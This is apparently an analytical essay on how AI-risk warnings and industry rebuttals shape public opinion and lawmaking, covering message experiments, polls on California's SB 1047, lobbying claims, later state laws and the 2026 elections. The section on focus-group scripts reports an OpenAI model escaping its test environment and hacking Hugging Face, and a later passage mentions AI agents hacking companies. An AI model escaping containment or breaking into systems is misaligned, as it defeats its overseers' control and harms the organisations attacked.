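Nearly two thirds of readers believed the promise of safety, but it didn't raise support. Perhaps they already assumed that rules would apply. The message also began by mentioning that many people worry about AI's risks, which may have cancelled out the reassurance.

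Nobody in the experiment read a warning, so it can't show whether the public services message would still persuade people who had read one. Someone can want AI in hospitals and still want the government to test it first, so the message, if it works, may make people keener on AI without reducing their support for regulation.

### Making the danger believable

The research firm Engagious compared a script in favour of safety rules with a "techno-optimistic" one in focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of the message. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), covers two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August.

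The safety script used in July cited the fears of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the next round, full details emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious rewrote the script to use this incident instead of the executives' fears. Most participants hadn't heard about it, many were horrified, and they no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering.

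The optimistic script did badly. People didn't believe its promises of rapid improvements in longevity, food production and the economy. This fits Teneo's finding that a modest promise about waiting times worked better than grander ones. But Engagious itself describes the script's arguments as weak, so industry might do better with its own script.

Engagious doesn't disclose who paid for the research, how it recruited participants, how many there were or what scores they gave. It also changed other parts of the safety script between rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the Hugging Face story may not have caused all of the improvement. The finding is still plausible, because an example that anyone can check doesn't depend on trusting a chief executive. The story may also persuade people of too much, because the incident shows that an AI can escape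 and break into computers, which is far less than an ability to kill everyone.

#### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares measured how people's estimates changed during an event on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the danger of extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that AI trained on human writing will be better at understanding human goals. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

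Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similar if companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. Kestin and Soares use the midpoints and report a rise from 50 to 70 percent.

The median makes the change look larger than it was. When people answer in ranges, the median can jump 20 points when a few people near the middle move up one range. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, or about 6 percent of the scale, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times. Hoes and Gilardi's five headlines had an effect of 7 percent of the scale on a different question, and their study had a control group.

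The change was largest among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who considered themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. These groups are too small to support firm conclusions.

The audience was self-selected, and only 89 of the roughly 180 people who came completed both questionnaires. The study had no control group, so some of the change may come from people feeling they ought to be more worried after an hour on the subject. Soares, the speaker, also co-authored the study. At most, the result suggests that a warning can still persuade a sympathetic audience despite a polite cross-examination. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning half the audience to hear the talk without Kestin's objections.

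### Which dangers people respond to

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* ranked extinction below every other danger it tested, but its method matters for what that means. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the researchers showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. A simple score for each message is

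$$\frac{\text{times chosen as most compelling} - \text{times chosen as least compelling}}{\text{times shown}}.$$

If people chose a message as most compelling 20 percent of the time and least compelling 35 percent of the time, its score would be −0.15. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had moderate scores.

The ranking suggests that a campaigner with room for one message should probably choose jobs or children. It doesn't show that messages about extinction fail to persuade people, because a ranking puts something last even if every message is persuasive. The summary of *From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes existential risk as the worst theme in every demographic group, but the detailed results place it fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

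Messages that people find compelling also may not lead them to act. In focus groups, people cared a lot about losing their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, not up to the government to protect them. The researchers wanted to find messages that would get people to sign petitions or contact representatives, but they didn't measure whether anyone did. They also report that concrete descriptions of risk did better than appeals to consensus on the same themes, which suggests that expert agreement may be a weaker basis for a campaign.

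In Britain, Teneo found that 24 percent of people said the most important drawback of AI was that it is outpacing regulation and may do large-scale or irreversible harm in unpredictable ways. Fraud and abuse came second with 22 percent, and the loss of middle-income jobs third with 15 percent.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Teneo asked what worried people, not what would make them act, and its statement about unpredictable harm didn't mention extinction. People may accept that AI could do terrible damage but lose interest when someone describes the end of humanity. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. So warnings about misuse start with a larger receptive audience than warnings about loss of control.

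### Four polls on one California law

In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of large AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Groups on both sides polled likely voters or residents about it and got very different results.

In its *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), David Binder Research asked about a proposal to test powerful AI for catastrophic dangers, such as biological weapons or an attack on the power grid, and add reasonable safeguards. The question included no objection, and 77 percent supported the proposal. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reported a poll by the firm Bold Decision in which voters first read that AI could bring California up to 11 million jobs, then that the law would make "small startup companies" pay huge fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats". The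 question didn't mention any danger from AI, and only 28 percent supported the bill.

The American Prospect reported that just before the final votes in the legislature, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll showing more opposition than support but didn't at first publish the full results. Anyone who saw only the headline figure couldn't have known how much the wording of the question had affected it.

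Two other polls included both sides. AIPI (2024) ran the first in July. It wrote the questions for the second, in September, with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI, and reported the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| Poll in 2024 | Sample | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | 800 | For | 77 percent | |
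| AIPI, July | 1,000 | Both | 59 percent | 20 percent |
| Bold Decision, August | 1,005 | Against | 28 percent | 46 percent |
| AIPI and Ball, September | 1,018 | Both | 62 percent | 25 percent |

With margins of error between three and five points, chance can't explain the 49-point gap between the highest and lowest figures. The obvious explanation is wording, since many voters probably knew little about the bill beyond what was in the question. The two balanced polls agree closely, and the one Ball helped write deserves the most trust because each side could object to unfair wording before anyone saw the results.

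AIPI and Ball also asked voters which side they agreed with after hearing more arguments, and again after being told which prominent people and groups were on each side. Agreement with the supporters fell from 54 to 48 percent, even though the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were named among them. The named supporters also included Elon Musk, and the critics included former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. Agreement with the supporters fell from 61 to 50 percent among Democrats but barely changed among Republicans, from 46 to 47 percent. Democrats may have been reacting to Musk and Pelosi more than to the scientists.

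Support for a ban also depends on the alternative. In AIPI's 2026 survey, 63 percent preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, and 17 percent preferred no regulation. When the same people were asked to choose between the ban and safety requirements, 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent chose the requirements. Both advocates and opponents of a ban could therefore cite this survey to support their position.

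### Belief, priority and support

A person can believe that AI might destroy humanity, care more about the price of food, and still support a law requiring safety tests. Rebuttals don't affect these three attitudes equally.

Support for a particular law appears to be easiest to change. The SB 1047 polls suggest that hearing only the opponents' case can turn a large majority into a minority. When people hear both sides, most still support moderate regulation, but the majority is smaller than in polls that present only the case for it. These comparisons used different samples or proposals, so they can't show the exact size of the effect.

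There is much less evidence that rebuttals change *belief in the risk*. None of these studies measured belief in an AI catastrophe with and without a rebuttal. At Harvard, estimates rose despite the objections. In the focus groups, conservatives started out doubtful and became less so when they heard about a real incident. This suggests that it has become harder to call the danger science fiction, but it doesn't show how many people that claim still persuades. The inoculation experiments measured the effect of rebuttals more carefully, but they were about climate change.

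People have given AI low priority even when they were very concerned about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. That may be changing, since 74 percent of the likely voters in AIPI's 2026 survey expected AI to become a more important political issue. None of these studies tested whether hearing a rebuttal lowers the priority people give AI.

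The three attitudes can also change separately. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed a panel of Americans in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, with 1,241 people taking part both times. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent. There was no statistically significant change in the share expecting AI to be bad for the country (42 to 40 percent) or the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it (65 to 68 percent). Similarly, Engagious found in July that participants supported all six of the regulations it described, whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

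Opponents of an AI law can therefore argue that it is badly written, or that voters have more urgent problems, without having to convince anyone that AI is safe. Toscano and Stone randomly varied the party and AI policy of imaginary candidates, and found that voters in both parties preferred candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children. But those voters were considering one AI policy at a time, and in a real election a candidate who opposes such a law can talk about other issues.

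## How policymakers respond to expert warnings and industry rebuttals

Findings about the public may not apply to legislators, who have to vote on the bills in front of them, while voters can worry about AI for years without acting. Legislators also hear from people who seldom contact voters, such as lobbyists who want a particular clause changed. Few researchers have run experiments on legislators themselves.

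### What gets a legislator's attention

In late 2021, two political scientists worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices (Schiff and Schiff, 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*). Each office received one of six emails. Some told a story, some gave expert information with fact sheets, and the control emails only described the think tank. Half emphasised ethics and half emphasised technological competition. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

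The researchers counted an office as engaged if it clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar about AI. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. The gap between those two figures is small enough to be due to chance. Both increases are relative, so if 10 percent of the control offices had engaged, the rates would be 12.8 percent for expert information and 13.4 percent for stories.

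*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the stories as at least as "persuasive" as expert information. That claim is too strong, because a click shows only interest, and an aide might click a link to prepare a rebuttal. The expert emails also weren't consensus messages. Still, campaigners who write to legislators probably shouldn't expect facts from experts to get more attention than a good story.

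Seth Baum's idea of threatening the reputations of people who spread misinformation came partly from an experiment in Nyhan and Reifler's *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (2014). Before the 2012 election, Nyhan and Reifler randomly divided 1,169 legislators in nine states into three groups. One group received three letters about how a bad rating from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact could damage them. Another received letters saying only that researchers were studying politicians' accuracy, and the third received nothing.

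PolitiFact or somebody in the media questioned the accuracy of 1.3 percent of the legislators who received the warning letters, compared with 2.8 percent of the others. About 390 legislators received the letters, and 5 of them had their accuracy questioned. At the rate among the others, it would have been 11, so the result depends on about six people. It was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that the letters made things worse.

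Baum took the result to mean that the legislators made fewer false statements. Nyhan and Reifler think so too, but they measured public criticism, because nobody could check everything that 1,169 politicians said. The warned legislators got as much news coverage as the others, so they probably didn't stop speaking publicly, though they may have made fewer specific claims. The method can only discourage claims that a fact-checker can test, which excludes most forecasts about AI.

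*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Across both surveys, 64 percent wanted the government to regulate AI, and 54 percent didn't feel informed enough to make decisions about it. Support for regulation rose between the surveys, mostly among Republicans, who went from minority to majority support.

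Yet the officials' expectations of AI's effects, for example on jobs or surveillance, didn't change significantly. This doesn't fit well with the gateway belief model, in which beliefs and worry change before support does. The officials may simply have noticed AI more after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The second survey ran from 9 May to 20 June 2023, so some officials answered before the extinction statement of 30 May and others after it. Comparing the two groups might show whether the statement had any immediate effect.

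Experts may have the most influence before lobbyists organise. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and studied AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. It found that deference to nonpartisan experts, especially academics, helped the parties compromise. Compromise became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and bills moved from studying AI to regulating it.

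### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 attracted heavy, coordinated lobbying. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) explains that the final version covered AI models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to adapt from another such model. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass deaths from a weapon or a cyberattack causing over $500 million in damage. They would also have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors every year, and be able to shut down any copy of a model they controlled.

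The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener compared the fight that followed to the gang war in *West Side Story*, with AI safety experts on one side and leading venture capitalists on the other.

But experts were divided over the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it. In September they joined current and former employees of AI companies in arguing, in an open letter quoted by California Compute, that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks" and that companies could feasibly test for these risks. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, opposed the bill, as did a group of researchers at Caltech. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat in Congress, objected in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that the bill focused on "hypothetical risks rather than demonstrable risks".

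Lofgren objected to the warnings themselves, but Li mainly objected that SB 1047 would harm open-source software and small developers. Someone could share Li's objections and still agree with Hinton about the danger. A governor who counted the experts for and against the bill would therefore have learned little about how many feared a catastrophe.

#### Which claims about the bill were false

Brookings checked four of the opponents' most common claims against the bill's text. The table shows the results and what legislators changed.

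| Claim | What the text supported at the time | Change to the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must guarantee that their models are safe | False: the bill asked for "reasonable assurance", which it said did not mean certainty | "Reasonable care" instead |
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | False: perjury requires a statement that the person knows is untrue | Civil instead of criminal penalties |
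| The shutdown rule would end open-source AI | Disputed: one clause covered only models the developer controlled, but another had no such limit | The same limit in both clauses |
| The bill would regulate start-ups and academics | False for nearly all of them, because of the high thresholds | A minimum training cost |

The first claim appeared in the *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), whose signatories wrote that developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused". The claim about jail came from a letter organised by Y Combinator, a start-up investor. Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's firm, launched a website against the bill with a form letter for voters to send, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

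Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the jail claim "categorically false". He wrote that honest mistakes and wrong predictions aren't perjury. He added that people could already sue any developer whose model harmed them, whereas under SB 1047 only the state's attorney general could sue.

In its reply of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury. But the firm argued that company officers would have to swear to guesses about unlikely dangers, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every risk they could think of, making the lists useless. This is a reasonable objection to the rule, but it is very different from the claim that people would go to jail for failing to predict misuse.

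The argument about start-ups was partly about what counts as one. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that some of the AI start-ups it had funded had raised well over $100 million to train models. The bill may well have covered such a company, but most people would picture a start-up as much smaller. The firm also predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. Because this was a forecast, nobody could have called it misinformation at the time.

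Wiener overstated his case too. He wrote that the bill "does nothing to stifle" open-source development. Brookings disagrees, because a jury might decide that releasing a dangerous model for anyone to download wasn't reasonable care. Wiener also called the claim that companies would leave California simply inaccurate. He had a good legal argument that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in the state, wherever its headquarters were. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the text contained no such condition. Wiener's claim that companies wouldn't leave was also a forecast.

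*Lies and deception*, a strongly worded newsletter post against the bill's opponents, describes how some of them cited others. Nancy Pelosi cited other members of Congress when she came out against the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and those members in its own letter. Wiener's supporters said in *Setting the Record Straight* that the members of Congress had got a basic fact wrong, because the bill didn't require developers to follow federal testing guidance. Counting the members, Pelosi and OpenAI as separate judgements would be the same mistake as treating every signature on a warning as independent.

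#### The governor's reasons

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) gives three main reasons. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill also took no account of whether anyone was using a model for something risky. Finally, he wanted a law based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

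Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He didn't repeat the false claims about jail or guarantees. Judging by his stated reasons, the experts persuaded him that there was a danger but not that this bill was the right response.

Newsom's reasons are open to criticism. California Compute replies that no bill can anticipate every future risk, so the state should have started with the largest models and extended the law later. He also worried about hindering innovation, but including smaller models would have put more companies under the law.

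Newsom may have had reasons for the veto beyond those he gave in his veto message. He mentioned that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He wasn't following public opinion, since about six in ten voters supported the bill in the two polls that presented both sides.

False claims may still have affected the outcome. Brookings thinks the claim about guarantees probably helped get the bill's "reasonable assurance" standard replaced with "reasonable care", which Brookings considers less strict. If so, the claim weakened the bill before it reached Newsom, whether or not he believed it.

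### The state laws that followed

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another AI safety bill by Wiener. New York and Illinois then passed laws of their own. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the three. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours and applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028.

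The difference in content probably best explains Newsom's change of mind. SB 53 mostly makes companies disclose what they are doing and has no equivalent of SB 1047's shutdown rule. A threshold based on revenue also addresses the complaint about start-ups better than one based on training costs, since a young company may spend $100 million on a model before earning anything.

But content can't explain everything. Illinois brought back outside audits, which had been one of SB 1047's more demanding requirements.

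The expert case had also changed, although researchers had not come to agree about extinction. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported that Newsom had asked several academics, including Li, to analyse the risks of leading models. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection and an incident reporting system, all of which are in SB 53. Newsom had therefore received specific advice from a group that included one of SB 1047's best-known critics, which may have been more useful to him than another warning from the bill's supporters.

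Politics may have helped too. All three governors were Democrats, and Congress had passed no comparable law. *Investigating the politics and content of US state artificial intelligence legislation* found that Democrats and liberals were more likely to support bills that protect consumers from AI. It also found that states made less AI policy when unemployment and inflation were rising, conditions unrelated to what scientists say about AI.

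### AI money and the 2026 elections

Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's co-author, lost his primary in June. By Sledge's count, the two AI networks had spent $21.3 million on the race, most of it in his favour. One race can't show whether the attacks worked, especially since the main advertisement against him was about immigration, not AI.

Spending can also influence lawmakers by frightening them, even if it doesn't sway voters. *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) summarised Politico's reporting that politicians in both parties were reluctant to oppose the AI industry, although large majorities of their voters wanted them to. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might drop a bill even if the money made no difference to Bores's defeat.

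The threat looked weaker by the autumn. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) says that Leading the Future, the network that opposed Bores, reported no new donations in the third quarter. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), in the AI news outlet Transformer, says that industry groups did badly while safety groups "won big". Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it had entered, in South Carolina. But Hashim didn't think AI had decided how people voted, except in some local races and ballot measures.

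An exit poll seems to contradict him. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites NBC's finding that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Both could be right, because a lifelong Democrat may care a great deal about data centres and still vote as she would have anyway. The poll question also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity bills. Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres, but none of those measures was about extinction.

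Gage also reports that two groups critical of the industry, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, targeted 11 candidates and that all 11 lost. This is less impressive than it sounds. If each candidate already had a 90 percent chance of losing, all 11 would lose

$$0.9^{11}\approx 31\%$$

of the time without any help from the groups. At 80 percent each, the figure is 9 percent. These sums treat the races as independent, and a national landslide makes a clean sweep more likely, because it hurts many of the same party's candidates at once.

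Lawmakers' interpretation of the election may affect policy more than what the election actually meant. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan argues that voters backed limits on AI and that her party shouldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them. She already had an AI bill of her own, so she had reason to read the results that way. Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than hers early in 2027, perhaps with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. If the Democrats end up with 56 Senate seats, they will need four Republican votes, and President Trump would still have to sign the bill.

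### Britain's call for human control

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has accepted the warnings more openly than most heads of government. In a speech on 30 November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

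But Burnham hasn't proposed a British law to match. A parliamentary committee had asked for an AI bill in September, and he indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A good argument for that order is that a law in one country can't stop developers elsewhere. It is also convenient, since a compact places no burden on British companies until somebody enforces it. Like Newsom in 2024, Burnham agrees with the experts about the danger but doesn't support the law that some people want in response.

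### What would show that warnings change laws

It is unclear how much the expert warnings contributed to AI safety legislation since 2023. Wiener published his outline of SB 1047 in September 2023, less than four months after the extinction statement, and later cited Hinton and Bengio in its defence. But he may have already wanted such a law and quoted the experts because they agreed with him. ChatGPT had also made AI a political subject before the statement came out. By 2026, legislators had seen AI agents hack companies, and they might have acted on that news even if no scientist had mentioned extinction.

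Looking only at laws that passed makes it harder to tell whether expert support helps bills pass. SB 1047 followed the same warnings as SB 53 but failed. Jacobson and colleagues studied only enacted state laws, so their study can't show whether trusted academics also testified for bills that failed. Researchers would need to compare similar bills with and without expert support, including those that failed.

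Amendments are better evidence of influence because they have dates and exact wording. Anthropic asked for a change to SB 1047 so that the attorney general could sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, and legislators made that change. So close a match is hard to explain without the company's influence. Hinton and Bengio endorsed the bill as a whole, so their influence is much harder to trace. If scientists asked for a clause that nobody else had proposed, and it then appeared in the law, that would be good evidence that they had influenced it.

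Interviews could help explain why a legislator agreed to a change. Politicians like to say they listened to scientists rather than donors, so researchers should interview aides and opponents separately and compare their accounts with emails and drafts from the time.

The strongest evidence would come from randomised briefings. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) describes an experiment that randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending proposals. A similar experiment on AI could give one group an accurate summary of expert opinion, another the industry's best rebuttal, a third both and a fourth neither. Researchers would then count how many legislators in each group co-sponsored or voted for a safety bill, a measure much closer to lawmaking than clicks on a link.

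If the study included all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators, each of the four groups would have about 1,800 people. If 10 percent of those without a briefing co-sponsored a bill, the researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to about 13 percent in a briefed group. In practice the groups would be smaller, because only some states have an AI safety bill pending at any time. Legislators also talk to one another, so those without a briefing would soon hear what was in the briefings. Nyhan and Reifler reduced that problem by sending their letters while the legislatures were out of session, but legislators don't vote on bills then.
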